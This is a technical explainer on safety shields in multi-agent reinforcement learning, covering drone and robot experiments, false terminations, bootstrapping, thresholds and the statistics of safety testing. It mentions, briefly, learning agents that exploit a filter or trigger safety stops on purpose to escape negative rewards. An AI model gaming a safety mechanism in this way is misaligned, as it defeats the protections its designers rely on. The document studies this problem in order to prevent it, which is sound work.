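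Galliera and colleagues' shield, which they call a safety filter, gives each drone a zone around the point it is steering towards. The drone's controller keeps it inside this zone. Before the drone moves on to a new point, the filter checks whether the new zone would overlap that of any drone within communication range. If so, the drone stays where it is. The safety metric is therefore the distance between two drones' points, and the threshold is the distance at which their zones touch. Galliera and colleagues prove that the zones never overlap if they start apart and neighbouring drones don't change their points during a check.

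The proof covers safety but not progress, so two drones trying to pass through each other's zones can block one another indefinitely. The researchers added no rule for resolving such deadlocks and left the drones to learn to avoid them.

Teams trained in four ways, each for one million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps. The penalty was 10 points for each action that triggered the filter. Every team, including the one trained without the filter, then flew 100 new episodes with it switched on. Coverage is presumably the share of time the chain connected the targets, and the ± figures are presumably standard deviations between test episodes.

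| Training | Coverage in tests | Interventions per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.6% ± 16.6 | 27.0 ± 12.3 |
| Filter | 50.1% ± 12.7 | 20.5 ± 7.5 |
| Filter and penalty | 45.0% ± 11.8 | 15.3 ± 7.8 |
| Filter, penalty and ending the episode | 10.9% ± 6.4 | 9.8 ± 5.7 |

Training with the filter improved both results, probably because the drones learned to plan around it. Adding the penalty reduced interventions by about five per episode and coverage by about five percentage points. Ending the episode prevented a similar number of further interventions but reduced coverage by another 34 points. For each intervention avoided, coverage fell by about one point with the penalty and more than six with termination.

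The filter protected every team in these tests, so fewer interventions did not mean fewer collisions. Galliera and colleagues suggest that drones trained with the filter alone may exploit it to perform better, for example by flying directly towards a target and letting the filter brake. This behaviour is acceptable only while the filter is on, so having fewer interventions would matter if the filter could fail or if the operators planned to remove it.

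In a separate comparison, some drones received a signal showing which neighbour had triggered the filter, while others learned only that their own filter had acted on the previous step. The drones that received the signal earned more reward and triggered the filter less often during training. The signal is easy to provide and requires no extra penalty.

### Why ending the episodes did so much harm

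A false termination occurs when a safety trigger ends an episode even though the agents are safe. In the drone experiment, the filter had already blocked the dangerous move before each episode ended. The drones were still apart and could have continued, so according to the paper's safety guarantee, all of these endings were false terminations.

All four teams trained for one million steps, so the last team had as much practice as the others, but probably in the wrong situations. In tests, it still triggered the filter 9.8 times per episode. If those interventions were evenly spread over 100 steps, an episode under the training rule would have lasted about ten steps. The drones would have spent most of their training near their starting positions and learned little about holding the chain together as the targets moved. This is an inference, because the paper reports neither the length of the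 training episodes nor the situations the drones reached.

Research on single agents suggests that ending episodes early limits exploration. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) placed a randomly moving agent in the middle of a map with lava. The agent visited a much smaller part of the map when touching the lava ended the episode than when it could walk through the lava. They call this limited state visitation and consider it the main difficulty with ending episodes early.

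The reward in the drone task may have made the problem worse. The team earned 100 points on every step with a complete chain, so it could lose far more from an episode ending early than from the 10-point penalty. If the learning algorithm treated each stop as a terminal state, the drones had a strong incentive to keep well apart, which would also have broken the chain. The paper does not explain how these endings were recorded.

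The experiment covers only one task and one learning algorithm, independent Q-learning with a network that all the drones share. The paper does not give the number of training runs, so the difference between 50% and 45% coverage could disappear in another run. The drop to 11% is much larger, but no team trained with termination and without the penalty, so their effects are hard to separate completely.

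### How false alarms add up in a team

Even a rare false alarm ends many episodes if any agent can stop the whole team. Suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on each step, that the alarms are independent, and that an episode lasts at most 100 steps. With n agents, the chance of a step without a false alarm is q = 0.99ⁿ, and the expected length of an episode is

(1 − q¹⁰⁰) / (1 − q)

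The table also shows how much of the training takes place in the second half of an episode.

| Agents | Expected length in steps | Episodes with no false alarm | Share of training steps after step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 63 | 37% | 38% |
| 3 | 32 | 5% | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.7% |

In one million training steps, the team of ten would begin about 96,000 episodes and finish about four. If the task gives reward only after step 50, fewer than 7,000 of the million steps would come from the rewarded part of an episode. More training would help very little, because nearly all the additional steps would also come from the beginning of an episode.

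To keep the average episode length above 90 steps, each of the ten agents could raise a false alarm on no more than about one step in 5,000. A trigger that checks every pair of agents needs an even lower rate per pair, because ten agents form 45 pairs. At a 1% false-alarm rate per pair, the average episode would last less than three steps.

Real alarms are rarely independent. If two agents come close to each other, both may raise an alarm on the same step, which stops the episode only once. In the extreme case where all ten agents always raise their false alarms together, the average episode length returns to 63 steps.

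One possible remedy is to stop the episode only if the same agent raises an alarm on two consecutive steps. With independent alarms, this would increase the ten-agent average from 10 steps to about 95. It would help much less with a miscalibrated sensor, which can give the same wrong reading for many steps. It would also delay a justified stop by one step, so the shield must keep blocking actions from the first alarm onwards.

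### Recording a stop that was not a real end

False terminations also distort what the agents learn from the steps they do complete. Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. Suppose that a false alarm stops an episode with 50 steps remaining, each worth a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps are worth

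1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹ = 39.5

If the algorithm treats the stop as a real end, it records a future value of zero instead of 39.5. In other episodes the same state leads to the full reward, so the learned value falls between these two figures. With the false-alarm rates in the table, it would be 31.9 for one agent, 22.0 for three and 9.5 for ten. The ten-agent team would value the next few steps and almost ignore everything later, much as it would with a discount factor of 0.90.

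A technique called bootstrapping corrects this by using the algorithm's own estimate of what would have followed. After a reward r and a move to state s′, the training target becomes

- r, if the episode really ended
- r + γ · V(s′), if something outside the task stopped it

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the last state. In the example, the second target is 1 + 0.99 × 39.5, or about 40, while the first is only 1.

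Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this method for single agents whose training episodes stop at a time limit. With bootstrapping, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. They note that the method is valid for any early stop that is not part of the task, which would include a false alarm. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later confirmed that it helps with time limits, particularly for two simulated robots that often reached the limit.

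Current software supports the distinction, but programmers can easily mislabel a safety stop. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming library that separates termination from truncation. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and the algorithm then sets all later value to zero. Truncation happens when time runs out, and the algorithm then estimates the later value. A safety stop depends on the state, so a programmer who follows these definitions literally would label it a termination. But if the agents are still safe and could have continued, labelling it a truncation gives a better training target.

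The program must also use the value of the state in which the episode stopped. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast code for these calculations, explains that the next entry in the agent's memory belongs to the following episode. The program therefore has to calculate this value separately.

When a shield blocks a dangerous action, the designer can combine bootstrapping with a penalty. The penalty discourages the agent from proposing such actions, and the bootstrapped value accounts for the reward still available from the safe state. After a crash that ends the task, the future value should be zero.

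But bootstrapping can't replace missing experience. If every episode stops at the same doorway, the agents have no data about the room beyond it, so the estimated value is a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. In a simulator, the designer could start some episodes in the situations where earlier alarms stopped the team.

The error works in the opposite direction when steps have negative rewards, as they do in many tasks that encourage agents to finish quickly. If each of the 50 remaining steps has a reward of −1, continuing is worth −39.5. An agent that can end the episode for a penalty of 10 points is better off doing so, and it will learn to trigger the alarm on purpose. The agents described earlier that collided to end their episodes had learned to do the same. The designer can prevent this by making the penalty outweigh the negative rewards of all remaining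 steps, or by bootstrapping, which still counts those rewards against the agent after a stop.

### Where ending the episode has worked

The case for termination comes mainly from research on single agents. Much of a training run can be worthless after a serious failure. A walking robot that has fallen, for example, may spend the rest of the episode on the floor, a situation that a good policy never has to handle. When Sun and colleagues trained three simulated walking robots, two versions of a standard algorithm failed to learn to move unless a fall ended the episode.

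They analyse termination using an "early-terminated Markov decision process", in which the agent has a cost budget and the episode ends with a special reward as soon as the total cost exceeds it. For a deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps, they prove that the best policy in this process is also the best policy that stays within the budget, provided the special reward is low enough. In their maze, the agent lost 0.1 points for each ordinary step and an episode lasted 32 steps, so an ending reward of −10 was always worse than continuing.

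The proof means that ordinary algorithms can solve a problem that would otherwise need special methods for handling a budget. Ending the episode also saves time, because the agent need not explore states it should never enter. If 40 of 100 states are forbidden, the theoretical advantage in worst-case reward lost during learning is at least 1.6.

Because the agent visits only a limited range of states, Sun and colleagues added a network that summarises its last few steps and helps it apply its experience to unfamiliar places. In the easier version of the maze, this agent succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs, compared with 4 for the best alternative. In the harder version it succeeded in 8, compared with 2.

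Some experiments ended the episode as soon as the agent incurred any cost, even though the budget allowed more. This worked well in those tests, but the same work describes a map on which it must fail. The agent starts inside a ring of costly ground and has to cross it once to reach the goal, which the budget permits. If the first step onto the ring ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside. Lowering the reward given when an episode ends early also made agents more cautious in several tasks, reducing both cost and reward.

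### Ending only the learner's record

A safety stop does not have to stop the machine. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present SAILR, a method for a single agent that ends the episode in the training data while a backup policy keeps the real system safe. It compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of following the backup policy, and intervenes if

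risk(s, a) − risk(s, backup) > η

where both risks assume that the backup policy takes over afterwards. A higher threshold η is more permissive. Suppose that η is 0.05 and the backup policy has a risk of 0.02. An action with a risk of 0.05 passes, but one with a risk of 0.40 does not. If the backup policy's own risk is 0.50, an action with a risk of 0.52 also passes. Wagener and colleagues consider this an advantage, since switching to the backup policy would hardly help in such a state.

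After an intervention, the backup policy takes control, but in the training data the proposed action leads to an artificial final state, with a penalty and no further reward. The agent therefore learns to avoid interventions, so that it can eventually operate without the shield. With post-shielding, by contrast, the agent may come to rely on corrections.

The paper proves two bounds for the trained policy after the shield is gone. The first limits its risk:

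risk without shield ≤ backup policy's risk + (η + σ) / (1 − γ) + ε

Here σ allows for errors in the risk estimate, and ε measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the modified training problem. With γ = 0.99, the threshold adds 100η to the bound on the risk, so keeping this term to 5% or less requires an η of no more than 0.0005. The experiments used thresholds of 0, 0.08 and 0.2. The last two would add 8 and 20 to the bound. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative at those settings, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

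The second bound limits the lost reward to 2P / (1 − γ) + ε, where P is the discounted probability that the policy used for comparison would trigger the shield. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point and γ = 0.99, so the highest possible discounted total is 100. If P is 10% for the best safe policy, the agent could lose up to 20 points, plus ε. A shield that intervenes too often against good actions can therefore reduce performance even when the theory guarantees safety.

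These results depend on two conditions that a designer can check. Ordinary rewards must not be negative, which removes the incentive to end an episode early, and every state in which the shield blocks an action must have another action that passes. Wagener and colleagues give an example in which the second condition fails. An agent earns 1 point by entering a state in which the shield blocks every action, and the penalty there is also 1. Because the penalty comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.99, so the agent gains 0.01 by entering the state. A larger penalty would solve this case, but it could also be too small if the delay were longer.

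In simulations, SAILR trained a point-shaped robot to follow a path within a narrow area and a two-legged running robot to keep part of its body at a safe height. It caused far fewer violations during training than the methods that used cost budgets. The running robot trained with a backup policy that planned 16 steps ahead also remained safe when the shield was removed after training.

With a simpler rule that looked only one step ahead, the robot committed no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the shield was removed. This is probably because the rule left no allowed action in some states. Training without violations is therefore poor evidence that the shield can be removed. In the same study, larger penalties made the final policy safer but reduced its reward.

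### Handing over to a policy that returns to the start

When an episode ends on a real robot, a person may have to put everything back in place. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train one policy to do the task and another to return the robot to its starting position. Before each action, the system estimates how well the second policy could recover afterwards. If this value is below a threshold, Q_min, the second policy takes over. A higher Q_min is more conservative. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the value is the estimated probability of success, so a Q_min of 0.4 requires at least a 40% estimated chance of getting back.

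In a small grid world with one agent, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushed a puck, a more conservative threshold achieved nearly the same reward with a third fewer manual resets. These early stops disrupt training less than an ordinary termination because the robot keeps learning on the way back. As the second policy improves, it can recover from more places, so the first can go further even though Q_min stays the same.

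A threshold that was too conservative could still prevent learning. Eysenbach and colleagues used several networks to estimate the chance of recovery. In the grid world, when Q_min was large, the agent failed to explore if the rule stopped an attempt when any network's estimate, or the average estimate, was below Q_min. It explored efficiently only if the rule required every estimate to be below Q_min. In more realistic simulations, the choice between these rules made little difference.

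None of these single-agent methods directly solves the problem of a false alarm stopping a whole team. A team version of *Leave no Trace* would need to estimate whether all the agents can return together, because two robots that could each return alone might block each other in the corridor.

### When to end an episode

A crash that makes the rest of the task impossible is the clearest reason to end an episode. The designer should treat it as a terminal state and make sure that no agent can gain by causing it. If a crash only delays the robots by a few seconds and they can separate and carry on, ending the episode may deprive them of useful practice in recovering.

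Ending the episode is also reasonable when the shield has no safe action left. Real machines need a safe way to stop. Cutting the power protects people near a slow warehouse robot, but it would make a drone fall. The algorithm should record a stop that prevents a crash differently from a crash, because the two have different consequences.

A team that will later operate without its shield needs an incentive to avoid interventions. Ending the learner's record of the episode when the shield intervenes, as SAILR does, can provide one if a reliable backup policy keeps the agents safe and the reward and allowed actions meet the method's conditions. In a team, a penalty is the less risky option to try first, since the drone experiment lost much less coverage with a penalty than with termination.

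When the fallback action leaves everyone safe and the shield will stay in place, the episode should normally continue. If one agent keeps triggering the shield, the system can hold that agent still while the others work, as long as its position does not endanger them. In the corridor, the system should not send both robots back to the start just because the shield blocked B's advance. But if they are already facing each other in the narrow stretch and neither can reverse, the system should stop them both.

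## Measuring whether the threshold is right

No single number shows whether a threshold was a good choice. In the drone experiment, the team that triggered its shield least often was also by far the worst at its task. A low collision rate can be misleading in the same way. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested teams of three robots that had to reach their goals among four obstacles. With one method, only 4.7% of episodes had a collision, but no robot reached its goal.

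### What to record

At every step, the system should record each agent's proposed action, the action it carried out, the shield's score and the threshold. The designer can use the scores to check which actions a different threshold would have blocked, but not how the episode would then have continued. The following measures cover most of what the designer needs.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
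| Violations during training | number per 1,000 joint actions, and the total for the whole of training |
| Violations after training | share of test episodes with a violation, using frozen policies, with the shield on and (in a simulator) off |
| Interventions | blocked actions divided by proposed actions, separately for each agent |
| False blocks | share of a random sample of blocked actions whose true risk was acceptable, estimated by replay |
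| False terminations | share of safety stops after which the agents could have continued at an acceptable risk, estimated by replay |
| States visited | number of different joint states, or of cells in a grid laid over them |
| Reward | average task reward per test episode, without penalties from the shield |
| Time to competence | training steps until the average reward reaches a fixed target and stays there |

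Team averages can hide differences between robots. In the corridor, an average intervention rate of 5% could mean that both shields intervene equally often, or that B's shield blocks 10% of its proposals and A's blocks none. The count of visited states should use joint states, because each robot may have been in every part of the corridor without ever meeting the other, and the team would then have had no practice in giving way. A collision should count once for the team, however many robots it involves.

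After a violation, the action's stored score helps to tell a bad threshold from a bad metric. If the score was just inside the limit, a slightly more conservative threshold would have blocked the action. If the score marked the action as almost harmless, only a threshold that blocks nearly everything would have stopped it. One such case may be chance, but several suggest that the metric is wrong.

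### Replaying blocked actions

The designer needs a simulator to find out what would have followed a blocked action. At each intervention, the system saves the simulator's complete state, including the agents' speeds, their current policies and any memory those policies use. The designer later takes a random sample of these saved states, carries out the blocked action in each one and runs the simulation to the end of the shield's horizon. Repeating each run with different random seeds estimates the action's risk.

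Actions with a risk close to the limit need many repetitions to classify. Suppose the limit is 5% and the true risk is 3.2%. After 200 repetitions, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show reliably that the risk is below the limit. After 1,000 repetitions, the margin is 1.1 points, which is narrow enough. A few dozen repetitions are enough to show clearly that an action with a 64% risk is dangerous.

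The risk of A's advance in the corridor depends on what B does, so the replay also needs a rule for choosing B's action. The right rule depends on the shield. A central shield receives B's proposed action as an input, so B should repeat that action in the replay. A separate shield for A does not receive it, so the replay should sample a new action from the policy B had at the time. If the shield has to guarantee safety whatever B does, the replay should use B's most dangerous action.

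The risk measured in a replay also depends on what teammates do after the first step. Teammates that have always trained with a shield may never have been in the situation that a blocked action would have led to, and they may react badly to it. The measured risk then reflects their inexperience as well as the danger of the action. The designer can run the replay again with teammates that brake or stay still. If the risk is 30% with the learned teammates and 2% with the careful ones, blocking the action was right for this team, but the team may be able to learn to handle it.

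The same method works for false terminations, with the replay starting from the state in which the episode stopped. Replaying a sample of allowed actions can also reveal missed dangers before they cause an accident on real machines.

### Counting violations until the agent is competent

An agent that does nothing rarely has an accident, so it helps to count violations only until the agent can do its task. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated walking robots with a measure called *falls-to-success*, the number of falls in training before the robot's average reward reaches a target and stays there for a set period, about 5% of the training record. The waiting period prevents a brief lucky stretch from counting as success. On one of the robots, the standard algorithm PPO succeeded in five of ten runs, but all ten would have counted as successes without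 the waiting period.

Some runs never reach the target. Daneshmand and colleagues report how many runs succeeded and average the number of falls over the successful runs only. If the average also included each failed run's total falls, a robot that never walked and never fell would appear safest.

SafeExplorer trains one robot at a time, with a separate recovery controller that takes over when the robot's height and tilt differ too much from an upright posture. The threshold is the largest difference allowed, and it grows during training. The robot's main policy learns from the steps it controlled itself and imitates the controller's actions only when the recovery succeeded. The table compares SafeExplorer with PPO without a recovery controller, over ten runs each.

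| Robot | Training falls, PPO | Training falls, SafeExplorer | SafeExplorer runs that reached the target | Falls before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 3,899 | 15 | 3 of 10 | 27 |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 10 of 10 | 24 |
| Go1 (four legs) | 17,458 | 830 | 10 of 10 | 154 |

SafeExplorer reduced the total number of falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21. None of the five comparison methods reached the target with Ant in any run. The last figure for HalfCheetah is higher than its average total because it covers only the three successful runs.

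The ranking of methods depends on the reward target. HalfCheetah's target of 4,800 came from a version of the task in which episodes never end early, and no method's average reward reached it. At a much easier target of 2,400, a Lagrangian version of PPO succeeded in all ten runs with about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine with about eight. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore report results for seven targets per robot.

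The comparison also assumes that a recovery controller already exists. Training the Ant controller took 17,723 falls. If the falls from training each controller are counted against a single training run, the reductions shrink to factors of 21 for HalfCheetah, 2.0 for Ant and 2.8 for Go1. Reusing a controller for more runs brings the reductions closer to the larger figures.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the recovery controller itself by replay. For each robot, they saved every state in which the controller took over during one training run, then restarted it from each of those states. It prevented a fall in 99.8% of cases for HalfCheetah, 97.0% for Go1 and 91.3% for Ant. When the main policy did not imitate successful recoveries, Ant's figure dropped to 70.4%, because the policy got into situations that the same controller could not handle. The quality of a fallback action therefore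 depends on the states in which the learning agent tends to need it.

For a team of robots, the same measure could count collisions instead of falls. The reward target should then include a minimum for each robot, since the team's average may reach the target while one robot is stuck in a corner.

### Comparing several thresholds

In a threshold sweep, the designer trains the team at several thresholds and keeps everything else the same. Values such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 cover a wide range with few runs. A team trained in a simulator without a shield serves as a baseline. Most published comparisons of fixed thresholds use only two or three settings, but building shields for more settings need not take much computation. The software by Pranger and Könighofer calculates all the risks once before training, and the designer can then use the stored values to build a shield for any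 threshold. If each agent has its own shield, it makes sense to start with one threshold for the whole team, because five values for each of four agents would make 625 combinations.

Each threshold needs several training runs with different random seeds. In Daneshmand and colleagues' study, a simplified version of SafeExplorer earned an average of 3,870 points on HalfCheetah over five runs, but only 2,608 over another ten. All runs should have the same number of training steps. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that shielded agents have longer episodes because they lose less often, so giving every agent the same number of episodes would favour the shielded ones.

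After training, the designer freezes the policies and tests them all with the same starting positions, episode length and amount of exploration. The designer tests each team with its own shield to measure how well the complete system performs, then tests every team with the same shield, as in the drone experiment, to compare the policies fairly.

A plot of reward against violations, with one point per run, then shows which thresholds are worth considering. The designer can drop any threshold that brings less reward and more violations than another. Among the rest, the best choice is the one that earns the highest reward while keeping violations within the limit. Rerunning that threshold with new seeds is worthwhile because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

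Daneshmand and colleagues ran such a sweep with ten runs per setting. In each setting, they held the permitted distance from upright at a fixed percentage of its usual maximum, so a smaller percentage is more conservative. Each cell gives the reward, then the number of falls in training.

| Permitted distance | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,053; 1,400 | 990; 4 | 2,852; 2,010 |
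| 50% | 2,272; 3,487 | 1,322; 8,233 | 5,409; 390 |
| 75% | 3,154; 5,038 | 724; 17,854 | 5,558; 813 |
| 100% | 3,904; 3,746 | 469; 25,700 | 5,817; 1,466 |
| Growing during training | 3,855; 15 | 2,698; 866 | 5,509; 830 |

For Go1, the most conservative setting had both the lowest reward and the most falls, so the designer can rule it out. The paper does not explain this result. One possible reason is that about 3% of Go1's recoveries failed, so a setting that triggers many more recoveries can also cause more falls. The other three fixed settings trade more falls for higher reward. Going from 50% to 100% raises the reward by about 8% and nearly quadruples the falls.

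Ant fell only four times at 25%, but its reward of 990 suggests that it mostly stood still. It gets one point per step for staying healthy, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. For HalfCheetah and Ant, no fixed setting came close to the growing one. A sweep of fixed values can therefore miss the best solution if the threshold should change during training.

If even the best threshold gives poor results, the metric may be the problem. In a simulator, the designer can also try a shield that uses the true probabilities, as Brorholt and colleagues did. The difference in results between the two shields shows how much performance the agents lose because of errors in the metric, and a different threshold is unlikely to recover all of it.

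### How many test episodes a safety claim needs

Suppose that a team completes N test episodes without a violation. If the true chance of a violation in an episode is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For N = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. Since p is approximately 3 / N, claiming a violation rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 episodes without a violation, and claiming one below 0.01% requires about 30,000. Either claim is still possible after a few violations, but it requires more episodes.

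| Violations in the test | Upper bound after 300 episodes | Episodes needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the result looks good enough will eventually approve some unsafe teams. The episodes must also be independent, with new starting conditions each time and no learning in between. Thirty episodes with ten robots count as 30 samples, not 300, because robots in the same episode affect one another.

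A bound on the collision rate applies only to the mix of episodes used to calculate it. In Gadipudi and colleagues' main result, policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a shield, which gives an upper bound of 0.17%. That bound applies to the average over six setups, two of which had only one robot. Each setup had 300 episodes, so the bound for a single setup is 1%. Those 300 episodes came from three separately trained policies, and the 100 episodes for each policy support a bound of only 3%.

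Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, propose a more general test for teams. An episode counts as safe if the number of agents lost does not exceed a limit ω. The test uses N episodes, of which the designer may discard k, and m is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. If

C(k + m − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

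then the chance of an unsafe episode is at most ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − β. The sum runs from i = 0 to k + m − 1, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With k = 0 and m = 1, the formula becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For β = 0.05 and 300 episodes, this again gives a bound of about 1%. With m = 1 and k unsafe episodes discarded, it gives the same bounds as the table.

The test requires many more episodes when m is larger. The calculation includes m because training may have fitted the policy to the same episodes used in the test. With 100 parameters, a bound of 1% requires about 11,700 episodes, and with 10,000 parameters about a million. Neural networks often have more parameters than that. Hazra and colleagues conclude that ε will be very small if m is smaller than N and both β and k are small, but they report win rates and driving performance from their experiments,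 not values of ε. Freezing the policy and testing it on new episodes is usually more practical, because the simple calculation is then valid for a network of any size.

Hazra and colleagues suggest setting ω to one less than the number of agents, so that at least one survives. This may be reasonable in the video game StarCraft II, one of their two test environments. But in the other, a driving simulator with ten cars, an episode could count as safe even if nine cars crashed or left the road.

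### Testing without the shield

Tests with the shield on do not show what the agents have learned about safety. Könighofer and colleagues examined this in a two-player version of the game Snake. One snake learned while the other followed an already trained policy. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a crash for every available corridor and blocked any corridor whose risk exceeded a threshold λ.

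The learning snake earned 10 points for each apple and 100 for winning, and it lost 100 for losing. Cutting off its opponent was one way to win. Some versions had an "informed" shield, which also subtracted 100 points from the learner's estimate for every action it blocked. During training, all the shielded snakes earned more than the unshielded one. Each final policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

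| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Reward without shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78 | 96 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39 | 93 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60 | 98 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45 | 97 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed about equally well. With it off, the snake trained without a shield was clearly the best and crashed less often. A second kind of snake, which had no incentive to attack its opponent, gave similar results.

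The shielded snake never crashed, so it never received the penalty that would have lowered its estimate of a dangerous action. Such an action could still look attractive, and the snake was free to take it once the shield was gone. Informing the snake about blocked actions through a penalty helped, but did not fully solve the problem. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to actions that might lead to a crash several steps later, not to the crash itself. The shielded snake also lacked the practice in escaping from danger that an unshielded snake gets.

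Gadipudi and colleagues have since found a more extreme case in teams of robots, where the shield replaced unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. When the shield was removed after training with SAC, a standard algorithm, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. One cause was a familiar problem with post-shielding, in which unsafe proposals get credit for the results of the safe actions that replace them. Another was that the training data contained hardly any near-collisions.

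The solution has two parts. The policy learns only from the actions that the robots actually carried out, and it imitates the shield's corrections in thousands of artificial near-collisions, which no robot has to experience. With this training, robots that each observed only their own surroundings completed the 1,800 episodes without a collision. But when three robots observed the whole scene with four obstacles, 7% to 8% of episodes still had a collision.

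Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound that a designer can use before switching a shield off. If the policy reduces the safety margin at most ν metres per second faster than the shield would allow, the margin never falls below −ν / α, where α is the shield's limit on how fast the margin may shrink, expressed here as a rate per second. With ν = 0.1 and α = 2, the robots can come at most 5 centimetres too close, which is harmless if the shield kept a buffer of 10 centimetres. The bound assumes that the robots start with a sufficient margin and can change speed instantly.

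The intervention rate gives an early indication of whether a policy depends on its recovery controller. At the end of training, SafeExplorer's controller no longer intervened for HalfCheetah or Ant, and both earned as much reward without it. It still intervened on about 5% of Go1's steps. Without it, Go1's reward dropped from 5,384 to 4,800, and the robot fell in roughly two out of five episodes. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the controller as a permanent part of the system.

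Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee note in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) that a high intervention rate may simply mean that the agent relies on the shield. If the designer adds a penalty for interventions, its size can affect both the number of interventions and the return. In an experiment with one simulated quadrotor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), the average number of interventions was 170 without a penalty (return −177), 0.5 with a penalty weight of 0.5 (return −25), and 39 with a weight of 2 (return −156). The heaviest penalty therefore gave only a slightly better return than no penalty.

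The shield must stay on if the team exceeds its violation limit without it, or if nobody has tested the team without it in a simulator. It should also stay on if a violation could cause serious harm and the real environment may differ from the tests. A permanent shield need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a single agent trained with a filter can still learn the best safe policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

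The main reason to remove a shield is the computation and communication it requires. For 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' central shield took 16.9 milliseconds per step and had to receive every robot's proposed action, while the learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needed no communication. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest removing the shield gradually as the policy becomes safer. In a team, the designer should test removal with all the shields off at once as well as one at a time, because a robot can seem safe without its shield while its teammates' shields are preventing the collisions.

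### Symptoms, causes and checks

Most of these problems have more than one possible cause, so the designer should run the check before moving the threshold.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Few violations, but reward has stalled | threshold too conservative; agents avoid the task | count joint states visited and goals reached; replay blocked actions |
| Interventions never decline | agents rely on the shield; many false blocks | test without the shield in a simulator; check which action receives the reward |
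| Few interventions, but violations continue | threshold too permissive; metric misses the danger | look up the scores of the actions before each violation |
| One agent has most of the interventions | the shields give another agent permanent right of way | compare intervention rates after swapping the agents' positions |
| A more conservative threshold brings more violations | fallback action fails; no action passes the test | replay the fallback action; count states with no allowed action |
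| Agents do well early in an episode and badly later | false terminations cut training episodes short | plot the length of training episodes; replay from the stops |
| Safe with the shield, unsafe without it | no experience of danger; unsafe proposals get credit for safe results | keep the shield on, or retrain and test again |
| The best threshold changes with the random seed | too few runs; violations too rare to compare | add runs and test episodes before choosing |
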